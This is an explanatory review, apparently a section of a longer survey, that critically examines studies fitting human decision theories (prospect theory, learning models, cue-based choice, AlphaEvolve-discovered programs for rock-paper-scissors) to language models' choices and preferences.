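The result is harder to interpret as evidence about preferences in general. The prize existed only as a sentence in a prompt, which a model may treat as irrelevant to the task, and the prompts included an instruction to focus solely on the topic. Harmful prizes did lower the quality of the work, so the models didn't ignore the prizes altogether, but they may have learned that response when developers trained them to avoid assisting with harm. Exhortation is a direct instruction to try harder, whereas a prize works only if the model connects better writing with a better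 chance of the outcome.

The researchers also did not run the experiment on people. A conscientious translator might work equally carefully whether the fee went to a favourite charity or to one they cared less about, and we wouldn't conclude that the translator had no preference between them. Zhou and Ackerman have good grounds for saying that coherent choices are not evidence of motivation, but four writing tasks and a few smaller checks are not enough to support their further claim that such preferences "affirmatively do not serve as behavioral incentives".

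Preferences might also affect what a model chooses without affecting how hard it works. *When do LLM preferences predict downstream behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found some evidence of this. According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, models' preferences predicted their donation advice and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. A bias in a model's ranking of countries could therefore matter a great deal if someone asked the model to allocate aid, even if it never wrote better essays when promised aid for a country it favoured.

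### Inferring preferences from medical decisions

Asking a model to choose between actions with uncertain results brings the test closer to revealed preference. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, using simplified medical cases about heart disease, diabetes, and fever or crying in children. The model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision.

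The researchers assumed that a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral each have a cost, and that the model tends to choose the action with the lowest expected cost. If the probability of illness is p, the expected costs are

- diagnosing the condition: (1 − p) × cost of a false alarm
- ruling it out: p × cost of a missed illness
- deferring: cost of deferral

Suppose the probability of illness, p, is 0.2, and the losses are 1 for a false alarm, 5 for a missed illness and 0.9 for deferring. The expected loss is 0.8 for diagnosing the condition, 1.0 for ruling it out and 0.9 for deferring, so diagnosing is best. If the loss for deferring were 0.5, deferring would be best.

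The decision alone does not reveal how much weight the model gives each kind of error. A model that diagnoses the condition might treat a missed illness as five times as bad as a false alarm, or it might treat the two as equally bad and put the probability of illness at 0.6. The researchers therefore asked the model separately for the probability and used its answer when fitting the weights. They also asked the model what weights it would use.

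| Model | Decisions matched by stated costs | Decisions matched by fitted costs | Decisions matched by fitted costs when the prompt gave the true probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 99.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 98.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 90.6% |

Yamin and colleagues conclude that the fitted costs describe the decisions much better than the models' own statements do, but the comparison favours the fitted costs because they were chosen to match the decisions. When the researchers asked Llama about costs in the context of a particular case, its stated costs matched 60.4 per cent of decisions, nearly the same share as its fitted costs. In some settings the models deferred almost every time. A very low cost of deferral reproduces that behaviour but reveals little about how a model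 weighs missed illnesses against false alarms.

A stronger test is whether the fitted costs predict how the models' decisions change when the prompt changes. The researchers told the models which costs to use and calculated how much this should improve their decisions, assuming the models' beliefs stayed the same. The predicted and actual improvements correlated at .56, so the method was useful but far from exact.

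The researchers then gave the models the true probability of illness. If the fitted costs had described stable preferences, the researchers could have predicted the improvement by replacing each model's estimate with the true probability and keeping the costs the same. Those predictions correlated at −.26 with the actual improvements. The correlation rose to .75 when the researchers refitted the costs to the new decisions, but that refit used the behaviour they were trying to predict.

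The refitted costs suggest that the failure occurred because the models deferred less often once the prompt included a probability, as if deferring had become more costly. A hospital that estimated a model's priorities from ordinary case notes could not assume that those priorities would stay the same after it added a risk estimate to each file.

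## Gambles and jam: theories of human choice tested on language models

Yamin and colleagues used a general method to estimate the weights given to different errors in medical decisions. Psychologists and economists also have theories specific to human choice, with adjustable numbers that have names such as "loss aversion" and "learning rate". These numbers are parameters of a formula and are unrelated to network parameters. When researchers fit such a theory to a language model's choices, they get values for the same parameters as they would for a person, which makes the two look easy to compare.

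### Prospect theory in one gamble

The best-known of these theories is prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 to explain why people's choices regularly depart from expected utility theory.

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave people and language models a choice between an 80 per cent chance of winning 5,000 and a certain 3,500. The gamble pays 4,000 on average, so anyone who wanted only the highest average would take it. Prospect theory replaces both the amounts and the probabilities with subjective versions:

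value of winning x = x^σ

value of losing x = −λ × x^σ

weight of a probability p = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

If σ is below 1, each extra thousand adds less value than the one before. If λ, the loss aversion parameter, is above 1, a loss counts for more than a gain of the same size. If γ is below 1, the person overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones. With γ at 0.7, a 10 per cent chance counts as 17 per cent and an 80 per cent chance as 68 per cent.

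Suppose σ is 0.9, γ is 0.7 and λ is 2.

| Calculation | Gamble | Sure amount |
|---|---|---|
| Average payoff | 0.8 × 5,000 = 4,000 | 3,500 |
| With the value curve | 0.8 × 2,133 = 1,706 | 1,548 |
| With probability weighting as well | 0.676 × 2,133 = 1,442 | 1,548 |

The value curve narrows the gap, and probability weighting then makes the sure amount more attractive. If the person stands to lose these amounts instead, both totals double and become negative. The gamble is now the less bad option, so the person who chose the sure gain takes the gamble when facing losses.

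Loss aversion did not affect either choice, because λ multiplied neither total in the first case and both in the second. Loss aversion matters when a gamble mixes gains and losses. With λ at 2, this person would accept an even chance of losing 100 only if the possible gain were more than 216.

Another parameter, decisiveness, multiplies the difference between the two totals. The logistic formula used for the flats then turns the result into a probability. Choices are almost random when decisiveness is close to zero, and the option with the better total is nearly always chosen when it is very high.

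### Learning which cards to avoid

Other theories describe how people learn from the results of their choices. In the Iowa Gambling Task, a player draws repeatedly from four decks of cards. Two decks pay large rewards but carry penalties that cancel them out in the long run. The other two pay smaller rewards with smaller penalties and leave the player better off. Players have to learn which decks are better by drawing from them.

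In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran 80 rounds of this game with 120 people in Xi'an and with five language models. They turned the decks into treasure chests and changed the payoffs so that the models could not just recall published versions. All five models did better than the people. In the last ten rounds, people still chose a bad deck 38 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for GPT-4o and less than 5 per cent for the other four models.

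The researchers then fitted a standard learning model. The player keeps an expectation for each deck and updates it after every round:

new expectation = A × old expectation + value of the latest draw

The last term applies only to the deck the player chose. The value of a draw follows prospect theory's curve, with α in place of σ, and the player tends to choose the deck with the highest expectation. The table gives the median of each fitted parameter.

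| Chooser | "Learning rate" (A) | Outcome sensitivity (α) | Loss aversion (λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.17 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.94 | 1.21 |
| o4-mini | 0.90 | 0.82 | 1.49 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.98 | 0.84 | 1.87 |

The models' choices depended much more on the size of a reward than people's did. Doubling a reward raises its value by 94 per cent with GPT-4o's α, but by only 24 per cent with the typical person's.

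The name "learning rate" is misleading, because A is the share of the old expectation that carries over to the next round. When A is 0.70, a result from ten rounds ago keeps only about 3 per cent of its influence, and when A is 0.98, it keeps about 80 per cent. Li and colleagues say that people weighted recent and past outcomes more evenly than the models did, but in their formula a lower A means weighting them less evenly.

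The models also had less to remember. Every prompt listed all their earlier choices and the results, whereas people saw the result of each round and their running total. A high A may therefore reflect the written record rather than a different way of learning. Giving people the same list, or removing old rounds from the prompts, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

The loss-aversion figures are just as hard to interpret. Prospect theorists usually put λ at about 2 for people, but in this experiment half the participants had a value below 0.6. Either they cared less about losses than about gains, or λ measures something else in this game.

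In a second game, the Cambridge Gambling Task, a coin lies under one of ten red or blue boxes. The player sees how many there are of each colour, guesses the colour and bets some of their points. Leaving out a term for favouring one colour, the fitted model gives the chance of guessing red as

r^α / (r^α + (1 − r)^α)

where r is the share of red boxes and α is now "probability distortion", with 1 meaning none. If six boxes are red, a player with no distortion guesses red 60 per cent of the time. But the best strategy is to guess red every time, and the formula can approach that only by making α very large. The language models almost always guessed the commoner colour. The researchers had capped α at 5, and the fitted values for GPT-4o and o4-mini were 4.98 and 4.99.

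Li and colleagues infer from the fitted value that the models see likely events as even more likely than they are. This doesn't follow, because a player who understood the odds perfectly and always backed the favourite would get the same value. The raw bets do show a real difference between people and models. People bet much more as the odds improved, while the models changed their bets less, and o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet about 90 per cent of their points whatever the odds.

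### Models that reason and models that converse

Some newer language models produce a long passage of reasoning before they answer. Ge and colleagues compared 20 models, some trained to do this and some not, with 360 people in the United States. They used three pairs of gambles, each with a gain version and a loss version. They either stated the probabilities or showed a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. They also swapped the order of the options and varied whether the model had to explain its choice.

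The well-known models fell into two groups. The choices of GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated between .86 and 1 with those of an imaginary chooser who always picks the option with the higher average payoff. For conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlation was below .5. Neither group chose much like people, and the closest match, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a correlation of only .42 with human choices.

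The conversational models' choices changed a good deal with the order of the options and with whether the question concerned gains or losses. The second effect, which psychologists call *framing*, is a well-known human bias, but these models were far more sensitive to it than the people in the experiment. The people were closer to the reasoning models in this respect.

Showing past payoffs instead of probabilities also changed the conversational models' choices much more than those of the three leading reasoning models. It brought people closer to choosing the option with the higher average payoff. Asking for a one-sentence explanation did the same for most conversational models, although asking for a mathematical explanation often undid part of the improvement. When Ge and colleagues compared related versions of open models, training in mathematical reasoning appeared to be the main difference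 between conversational and reasoning models.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, also found that reasoning moves models towards options with higher average payoffs. In a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, the fitted value curve was almost straight, probability weighting was slight and there was little sign of loss aversion. The model still departed from expected value in other ways. It strongly preferred a known 50 per cent chance to an unknown one, as people often do. It also showed the reverse of the *endowment effect*, people's tendency to demand more for giving something up than they would pay to get it.

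When the researchers then prompted the model to act afraid, it refused every gamble. Its loss aversion therefore couldn't be estimated in the usual way, from the point at which someone accepts half the gambles on offer. The model behaved more like a human when the researchers added a "fear" pattern to its activations, becoming more cautious but still responding to the odds.

Loss aversion was also weak in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026). Prospect theory described the choices of eight of the nine models best, partly because it could account for their preference for a sure amount over a gamble that paid the same on average. It could evidently fit these models well without loss aversion, the human trait it is best known for. The fitted values of λ ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, scattered around 1, which means no loss aversion.

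### Human names without human meanings

Researchers can fit a theory of human choice to anything that makes choices. Suppose a program always picks the option with the better chance of winning something, whatever the prizes are. As σ approaches zero, x^σ approaches 1 for every prize, so 5,000 and 3,500 become almost equally valuable and the theory predicts choosing the sure amount. The fitting procedure would give the program a σ close to zero, which a psychologist would read as extreme risk aversion. But the program has no attitude to risk, because the size of the prizes doesn't affect its choices.

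Two versions of the same theory can also give very different parameters when fitted to the same data. Ge and colleagues fitted the standard version described above and an alternative that omits λ and has separate decisiveness parameters for gains and losses.

| Choices fitted | Version | σ | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's | Standard | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| People's | Alternative | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.1's | Alternative | 0.87 | 0.81 |

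The two versions fit about equally well. In the standard version, people appear extremely risk-averse and seem to distort probabilities wildly. In the alternative, their attitude to risk is almost identical to GPT-5.1's, even though the two chose very differently. The difference instead appears in the decisiveness parameter, which for people is 96 with gains and 0.01 with losses. The second figure is the lowest value the researchers allowed, and it makes choices between losses almost random.

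Each of these gambles contained only gains or only losses, so the model's predictions for the loss gambles depend only on λ multiplied by decisiveness. For those gambles, a λ of 2 with a decisiveness of 3 predicts exactly the same choices as a λ of 3 with a decisiveness of 2. Ge and colleagues prefer the alternative version for this reason, and they warn against treating any of the fitted parameters as precise.

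Even under the alternative version, the human parameters depended on how the researchers presented the gambles. When people saw lists of past payoffs, their decisiveness was about 7 for both gains and losses, and the difference between the two disappeared. Neither result can be called a fixed human trait. Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022), in *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, had already raised this problem for models of human learning.

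A borrowed parameter is more credible if it changes when researchers change the thing it is named after. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, used a model of polite speech in which a speaker, commenting on a friend's bad cake for example, balances being accurate, making the friend feel good and appearing to care about both. When the researchers told language models to be informative or to be kind, the fitted weights moved in the expected directions, more sharply than they had for people with the same goals. On new data, the fitted parameters had an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for random ones. Outperforming random parameters is weak evidence, but the response to instructions gives the names some support.

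Another approach, which researchers have used with rock-paper-scissors, is to search for a formula without starting from a theory of human choice. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) kept such a theory but tested its predictions about the steps leading to a choice.

### When jam is a luxury

The theory comes from *A Cognitive Theory of Reasoning and Choice* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2026). Shleifer is an author of both papers. The theory holds that people first categorize a problem by comparing it with problems they have solved before. The category then determines which features of the options they attend to.

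Suppose a shopper is choosing between a plain jar of jam and a fancy one. In an organic farm shop, the jam may seem like a luxury, so quality will matter more. In a convenience store, it may seem like a staple, so price will matter more. A shopper who has recently bought many luxuries will also more readily see the jam as one.

In the theory, "attention" means the weights on price and quality, which Sun and colleagues estimated from choices. It is different from a language model's attention layers, which they did not examine.

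The shopper values each jar at

quality weight × quality − price weight × price

Suppose the fancy jam is 20 points better than the plain jam and costs 3 more, and the shopper's weights are 0.1 for quality and 1 for price. The extra quality is worth 2, which is less than the extra price of 3, so the shopper buys the plain jam. If a cue, such as the farm shop, doubles the quality weight, the extra quality is worth 4 and the shopper buys the fancy jam. The cue could also produce this choice by leaving both weights alone and adding a flat bonus of 1.5 to anything fancy, which would bring the fancy jam's advantage to 3.5, still more than the extra price.

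Seeing the shopper switch to the fancy jam does not reveal which of these happened. Other pairs of jars can separate the two explanations.

| Extra quality and price of the fancy jam | No cue | Quality weight doubled | Flat bonus of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 3 | plain | fancy | fancy |
| 30 and 5 | plain | fancy | plain |
| 5 and 1.50 | plain | plain | fancy |

A larger quality weight makes the shopper respond more strongly to every difference in quality, while a flat bonus gives the fancy jam the same advantage every time. To tell the two apart, researchers have to vary price and quality and measure how strongly each affects the choice.

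### Testing twelve models

The paper's questions covered 100 products, including chef's knives, fishing reels and electric toothbrushes; jam was only an illustration. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote five versions of each product at rising prices, without brand names, and GPT 5.4 scored their quality from 0 to 100. Pairing neighbouring versions in both orders gave 800 comparisons.

Each comparison appeared once with a neutral request and ten times with a cue. Each of the five types of cue had two versions, one meant to suggest a treat and the other a practical purchase. The cues for the chef's knife were roughly as follows.

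| Type of cue | Treat | Practical purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for shopping | Curious about knives and considering an upgrade | Replacing a worn knife without overpaying |
| Website | Specialist shop with staff notes on quality | Comparison page sorted by price |
| Payment | Birthday gift card | Ordinary bank account |
| Justification | Reward after a demanding project | No special reason |
| Way of thinking | How the knife would improve cooking | How to complete the purchase and compare trade-offs |

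That makes 8,800 questions. The researchers repeated them with ten prices for the more expensive product, from its original price to double, and then with five slightly different levels of quality. Each model tested on the full set completed about 140,000 trials.

They analysed the scores that a model gives to the answers A and B, the same scores that Buchanan and Foster used for investment portfolios. In simplified form, they fitted

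premium score − standard score = a × cue + b × difference + c × cue × difference

where "cue" is 1 for a treat and 0 for a practical purchase, and "difference" is the gap in price or quality. The number a is the flat bonus, and c is the change in sensitivity. In the jam example, doubling the quality weight makes c equal to 0.1 and a equal to 0, while the flat bonus makes c equal to 0 and a equal to 1.5. (The researchers used the logarithms of price and quality ratios, and checked that ordinary differences led to similar results.)

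### The right choices with the wrong sensitivities

All twelve models chose the premium product more often with a treat cue than with a practical one, and on average they were more than twice as likely to choose it. The justification cue had the largest effect, raising the share of premium choices by 248 per cent, and the payment cue had the smallest, at 36 per cent. Most of the gap came from the practical cues, since the models tended to choose the premium product even without a cue, and those choices were much closer to the ones they made with a treat cue than with a practical one.

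The theory also predicts that a treat cue should make a chooser less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality. Sun and colleagues could test this for ten models, which gave 50 combinations of model and cue type. Both predicted changes appeared in 26 per cent of the combinations, the opposite of both in 12 per cent, and just one of the two in the remaining 62 per cent. If each sensitivity had risen or fallen at random, about 25 per cent would have shown both predicted changes.

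Every model was less likely to choose the premium product when its price rose and more likely when its quality rose, so random answers do not explain this result. Doubling the price ratio reduced premium choices by an average of 15 percentage points, and doubling the quality ratio raised them by 44. The cues changed these sensitivities by precisely measurable amounts, but the directions varied. For example, Qwen 3 32B became more sensitive to both price and quality with the treat version of the way-of-thinking cue, and less sensitive to both with the treat version of the reason-for-shopping cue.

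The website cue produced both predicted changes in six of the ten models, more than any other cue, while the reason-for-shopping cue produced both in none. According to the paper's appendix, cues never mention price or quality, but the website cues mention both. That may be why they worked best, since telling a model that a page is sorted by price is close to instructing it to care about price.

The 26 per cent figure also depends on a strict reading of the prediction. At its simplest, the theory requires only that quality gain weight relative to price. If a cue raised the quality weight from 0.1 to 0.2 and the price weight from 1 to 1.2, quality would gain relative weight, but the combination would fail the test because sensitivity to price had also increased. Some of the 62 per cent may be cases of this kind. Even so, the sensitivities would support the theory much less than the choices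 do.

This part of the study excludes GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash because their developers don't reveal the scores for each answer. Cues affected these two models' choices more than Qwen 3 32B's, so they would have been among the most interesting to test.

### Sorting the problem first

A language model might still sort problems into categories, as the theory says people do, even if the category does not change the model's sensitivities in the predicted way. Sun and colleagues looked for signs of this in three ways and published results for seven Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models.

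The models saw eight example problems before a question with no cue. The examples included cues but no answers, so the models had no choices to copy. The models chose the premium product 49 per cent of the time when none of the examples suggested a treat, and 74 per cent when all eight did. The theory predicts this increase if the examples work like a person's memories of past purchases, although text in a prompt may be very different from a memory.

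The second test considered how practical or indulgent each product seems without a cue. Suppose products are scored from 0 to 100 for indulgence, a cue adds or subtracts 20 points, and anything above 50 counts as a treat. A cue can change the category of a product that scores 50 by moving it to 70 or 30, but a product that scores 10 or 90 stays in the same category. GPT 5.4 rated all 100 products, placing dish soap and measuring tape near the practical end and watercolour paints near the indulgent end. As predicted, cues affected choices most for products in the middle.

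That result may have a simpler explanation. Even a flat bonus changes the share of premium choices most when a model is undecided, because a share near 0 or 100 per cent has little room to move. If the models were most often undecided about the products in the middle, a flat bonus could explain the result without categories.

The last test addresses this objection by using the scores for A and B. Cues changed the difference between the scores less when the model already had a clear preference. A flat bonus would have added the same amount to the difference whether or not the model was undecided, so the result counts against a flat bonus. It also counts against the simple view that cues do nothing. The result fits the idea that a cue matters most when the problem is hard to categorise, but the researchers acknowledge that other theories could predict the same pattern.

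### Larger models and more reasoning

One explanation of context effects in people is that attention and thinking time are limited. If language models had a similar limitation, larger models and those that reason before answering should respond less to cues.

Neither larger size nor reasoning reliably made the models less sensitive to cues. The two larger Qwen 3 models were less sensitive than the two smaller ones, but the largest Gemma 3 model was about three times as sensitive as the smallest. Letting the Qwen models reason first did not reduce the effect of cues on their choices, and significantly increased it in two of the four. With reasoning, all four showed both predicted changes in sensitivity for the way-of-thinking cue, which is close to an instruction on how to weigh the options. For the other cue types, the effects of reasoning were inconsistent.

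Reasoning made models much less sensitive to framing in the gambles that Ge and colleagues used. A likely reason for the contrast is that a model can calculate a gamble's average payoff, while no calculation shows whether a better knife is worth another forty dollars.

The cues may also have been useful information. Every question ended with "Which option should I choose?", so the model was advising a shopper. If the shopper wants a replacement "without overpaying", recommending the cheaper knife is sensible advice rather than a bias. The payment cue carried the least information about what the shopper wanted, and it had the smallest effect. Sun and colleagues suggest that the most advanced models in their study may have responded most to context because they were inferring users' preferences.

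### The missing human group

Sun and colleagues did not give this test to people, but compared the models with the theory's predictions and with earlier studies of shoppers, some of which found that price sensitivity changes with the occasion. Those studies used different questions and mostly asked people to choose for themselves rather than advise someone else. Ge and colleagues and Li and colleagues tested people on the same tasks as the models, but the parameters they fitted were harder to interpret.

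Sun and colleagues conclude that decision mechanisms in language models differ from human ones, provided that the theory describes people accurately. Their conclusion depends heavily on that condition. If people answered the same 140,000 questions and also showed both changes in only a quarter of cases, the experiment would be evidence against the theory and would no longer show a difference between people and language models.

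## Rock-paper-scissors: computer-written models of people and language models

A theory of human choice may fit a language model's choices badly, and the poor fit alone doesn't show what the theory left out. According to *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, hand-written models don't capture the full richness of behaviour even in people, and even in the narrow tasks they were designed for. A neural network trained on the choices often predicts them better, but someone still has to work out what it learned. Another option is to have a computer write many short programs, test how well each one predicts the choices, and keep the best.

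In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used computer-written models to describe how people and language models play rock-paper-scissors.

### Three hundred rounds against a bot

In this version of the game, a win was worth 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1. A player who chooses at random, with equal chances for all three moves, has no pattern for the opponent to exploit. When both players do this, neither can gain by changing strategy, a situation called a *Nash equilibrium*. But random play wins only a third of rounds on average, so a player who wants to win more often has to find a pattern in the opponent's moves.

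The opponents were 15 simple programs, or bots. Seven followed a fixed rule, such as playing whatever beats their own last move, 90 per cent of the time. The other eight counted patterns in the player's moves, predicted the next one and always played the move that would beat it.

The psychologists Brockbank and Vul published 129,087 choices made by 411 people playing against bots in *Repeated rock, paper, scissors play reveals limits in adaptive sequential behavior* (2024). In late 2025, Wang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT 5.1 and the open model GPT OSS 120B play the same bots. Each model played 20 games of 300 rounds against every bot, making 90,000 choices in total.

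People and language models played under similar but not identical conditions. People saw the result of each round as it happened, whereas every prompt to a language model listed all the earlier rounds and included an instruction to consider the opponent's strategy. The models therefore had much less to remember, as in the card game that Li and colleagues used.

The two Gemini models and GPT 5.1 won more often than people did against the fixed-rule bots. Neither people nor models did much better than chance against the most complicated of these bots. The difference was clearest against the next two most complicated, which choose their move according to whether they won, lost or tied the last round. The Gemini models and GPT 5.1 did better against those two than people and GPT OSS 120B, who did little better than chance.

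The three stronger models also learned faster than people. People eventually reached a similar win rate, so much of their disadvantage came from the earlier rounds. GPT OSS 120B got worse as its games went on, perhaps because it couldn't make good use of a long record.

The adaptive bots were harder for both people and language models. Brockbank and Vul, in *Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents*, explain that to avoid losing to such a bot, a player has to recognise how their own moves are predictable. Against the two hardest bots, people and GPT OSS 120B won less often than random play would have, while the other three models did slightly better than random.

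### How the search writes a program

Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly edits programs. They adapted a procedure from *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (2025), in which Castro, Tomasev and colleagues applied an earlier system, FunSearch, to data from three species learning which choices bring rewards. For each species, the resulting programs outperformed the best existing cognitive models. Castro and colleagues presented the programs as hypotheses about how people and animals learn.

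The search has two loops, and the outer loop changes the program itself. It starts from a template that gives all three moves the same probability. Gemini 2.5 Flash receives a program to improve, along with a few earlier programs and their scores, and suggests changes to particular lines. AlphaEvolve scores the new version, and programs that score well become the starting point for further changes.

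The inner loop fits the program's adjustable numbers, and a program can have up to ten. For example, a program might add a bonus for repeating the last move, and the inner loop finds the bonus size that best predicts the recorded moves. It makes at most 10,000 small adjustments, each meant to improve the fit, and can restart from up to ten random points in case it gets stuck. Logistic regression on the flats needed only an inner loop because the researcher had already chosen the formula.

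The score for prediction is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the program gave to the moves the player actually made. If those probabilities were 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 over three rounds, the score is

(0.8 × 0.5 × 0.3)^(1/3) ≈ 0.49

The equilibrium always scores 0.33.

AlphaEvolve also scored programs on simplicity, using a measure from software engineering called Halstead effort:

effort = (distinct operators / 2) × (total operands / distinct operands) × total symbols × log₂(distinct symbols)

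Operators are symbols such as + and =, and operands are names and numbers. The line "score = x + y" has an effort of about 12, and "score = 3 * x + y" has an effort of about 29. Effort is only a rough guide to how hard a program is to understand. For example, enlarging a table from 3 entries to 27 may take only a few extra symbols.

Wang and colleagues searched for programs using half the games, then tested them on the other half by fitting each program's parameters to some of those games and predicting the rest. Many programs did almost equally well, so they chose the simplest one within 0.005 of the best score. Because they used the test games to make this choice, the reported scores are slightly too favorable.

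### Prediction against three baselines

The three baselines were the equilibrium, a formula from behavioural game theory, and a recurrent neural network, which carries activations forward from one round to the next. The formula extends *experience-weighted attraction* and combines learning from one's own results with learning what to expect from the opponent. Wang and colleagues gave it a separate set of values for every possible history of the last two rounds.

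In all five groups of players, the best evolved programs predicted moves better than the game theory formula, which easily beat the equilibrium. For people and GPT OSS 120B, the programs did about as well as the recurrent network, and for the three stronger models they did better. If a flexible network predicts no better than a short program, the program probably captures most of the regularity in the moves. This inference is weaker for the three stronger models, because the network evidently failed to learn some regularities that the programs captured.

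The scores still allow for a good deal of error. The simple program chosen for Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.491, so it typically gave the model's actual move a probability of only about one half.

### The programs for people and for Gemini 2.5 Pro

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Values stored | 27, by the player's last move, the opponent's moves and the player's next move | 27, arranged in nearly the same way |
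| Record of the opponent | 3 numbers, one for the recent share of each move | 9 numbers, for how often each move follows each other move |
| Moves updated after a round | The one the player made | All three |
| Effect of the opponent record | Determines which stored values apply | Predicts the points each reply should earn |

The program for people begins each update by looking up the value it had stored for the move just made. It then adjusts that value:

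new value = old value + rate × (result − old value)

With an old value of 1, a result of 3 and a rate of 0.25, the new value is 1.5. The other stored values fade a little each round. The program has one rate for results better than expected and another for worse ones. It fits its own values for a win, a loss and a tie instead of using the game's points directly.

Next, the program updates the shares of rock, paper and scissors in the opponent's recent moves, changing them more after results it values strongly. These shares determine how much each part of the value table counts towards the next choice. The program adds a bonus for one of the player's earlier moves and turns the totals into probabilities. After a surprising result, it makes the probabilities more equal.

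The program for Gemini 2.5 Pro updates the value of the chosen move in much the same way, with one rate for wins and another for ties and losses. It then calculates what the other two moves would have earned and updates their values too.

It also counts how often each of the opponent's moves follows each other move. Take a bot that usually goes from rock to paper, from paper to scissors and from scissors back to rock. Overall, it plays each move a third of the time, so its totals reveal nothing. But suppose the table shows that after rock, it plays paper 90 per cent of the time and each of the other moves 5 per cent. The expected points for each reply are

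- rock: 0.05 × 0 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.05 × 3 = −0.75
- paper: 0.05 × 3 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.10
- scissors: 0.05 × (−1) + 0.9 × 3 + 0.05 × 0 = 2.65

The program multiplies these figures by a fitted number and adds the results to the stored values. It also has bonuses for repeating the player's last move, for the move that would beat that move, and for the move that would beat the opponent's last move.

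The names in these programs, also written by a language model, can be misleading. The number labelled "stickiness bias" in the program for people appears to favour the move before last, although Wang and colleagues describe it as a tendency to repeat the last one. The program appears only to weight past values by the opponent's recent moves, without using the rule about which move beats which, but they list it among those that forecast the opponent's move and calculate the best reply.

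### Does a larger opponent table explain the wins?

Wang and colleagues conclude that the stronger models won more because they kept more complex models of their opponents. The program for GPT 5.1 tracks opponents in more detail than the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, recording what follows each pair of opponent moves. The programs for people and GPT OSS 120B record only overall frequencies.

This explanation does not fit well with the two bots that showed the clearest difference. One of them repeats its move after a win but changes after a loss or a tie. After playing rock it could play anything, depending on the result, which neither of the larger opponent tables records. Those tables will give the player little to exploit until the player is already winning most rounds.

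The 27 stored values are more useful here, because both players' last moves together determine the result. The program for people also has such a table. If its fitted numbers make the opponent's recent shares change quickly, those shares contain little more than the last move, and the table can represent the same patterns as Gemini's, which a comparison of the two programs' structures alone would miss.

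Another difference between the programs may explain the speed of learning. The two players' last moves can combine in nine ways, each with three possible replies. Each time a combination occurs, Gemini's program updates its estimates for all three replies, while the program for people updates only one. To find out how much this matters, researchers could remove the extra updates from Gemini's program, refit it and let it play the bots, then do the same with the larger opponent table.

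### A prompt that asks for human behaviour

Wang and colleagues searched for programs partly to avoid relying on theories designed for people. Yet in their published search prompt, they told the language model to "develop candidate models of human behavior". They also told it that the numbers would be fitted to one person at a time, although they fitted them to each whole group.

They don't say explicitly whether they used this prompt for the language models' moves. They probably did, since they describe it as the full prompt for two-player games and publish no other search prompt. The task instructions inserted into it may have differed. The program for GPT OSS 120B treats gains and losses differently, and a comment in the code credits prospect theory for this, so the search did draw on human psychology.

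The prompt influences which programs the language model suggests, but the recorded moves determine their scores, so a theory that predicts badly will not survive just because the prompt favours it. Features shared by the programs for people and for language models are therefore more doubtful evidence than differences between them. Both sets of programs learn values from rewards, but the same language model wrote all of them, probably after receiving the same request for theories about people.

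The prompt is a less likely explanation for the differences. Wang and colleagues refitted the numbers in each program to the other groups' moves. The program for people predicted every language model's moves less well than that model's own program did, and the language models' programs predicted people's moves less well than the program for people did. This is good evidence that people and these models played differently, and it doesn't depend on how we interpret the parts inside the programs. But the programs for the two Gemini models and GPT 5.1 predicted one another's moves nearly as well as their own.

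### Other programs that fit

That last result makes it harder to treat any one program as a literal description of how a model chooses. GPT 5.1's program has a larger opponent table than Gemini's, and the programs have different biases, but they predict these three models about equally well. This is the same identifiability problem as with Haiku's addition, and preferring the simplest program doesn't solve it.

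To check whether their chosen programs were unusual, Wang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise the programs with the best trade-offs between fit and simplicity for people and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then searched the summaries for key phrases. Nearly all these programs learned values from rewards, and most of those that fitted well included some model of the opponent. But AlphaEvolve makes new programs by editing old ones, so the programs may be similar because they were edited from the same earlier ones. Separate searches on the same data would be a better test, especially if the resulting programs differed from each other as much as the programs for people differ from those for Gemini.

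*Understanding human limits in pattern recognition* models the same human games very differently, using Hypothetical Minds, an agent in which a language model generates and tests ideas about the opponent. If people play this way, they might suddenly discover a rule and start winning. A program that gradually updates averages could still predict them fairly well as a group, because they would make their discoveries at different times.

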